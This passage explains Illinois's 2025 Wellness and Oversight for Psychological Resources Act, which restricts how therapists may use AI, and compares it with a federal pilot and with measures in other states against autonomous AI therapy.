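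Illinois adopted stricter rules in August 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* aims to ensure that qualified professionals deliver therapy, and to protect people from providers that include "unregulated artificial intelligence systems". Baker Botts' *Illinois enacts first in the nation guardrails on AI therapy* explains that licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and billing, and for supplementary tasks, such as keeping records and analysing anonymised data. They may not let it communicate with clients as a therapist would, make therapeutic decisions independently, or produce treatment plans they have not reviewed.

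The law also bars therapists from using AI to detect emotions or mental states. This could affect chatbots and some prediction tools, such as software that estimates a patient's mood from messages. The state's professional regulator, the IDFPR (2025), can investigate suspected violations and impose fines of up to $10,000.

Illinois appears to ban AI from therapeutic conversation even when a clinician supervises it. A service like Unpacked, in which software conducts the sessions and a clinician reviews them, appears to meet the federal pilot's conditions but conflict with the state law. Fierce Healthcare reports that several other states are introducing measures against autonomous AI therapy. These states may allow the supervised services that Illinois appears to forbid, depending on how they define "autonomous".
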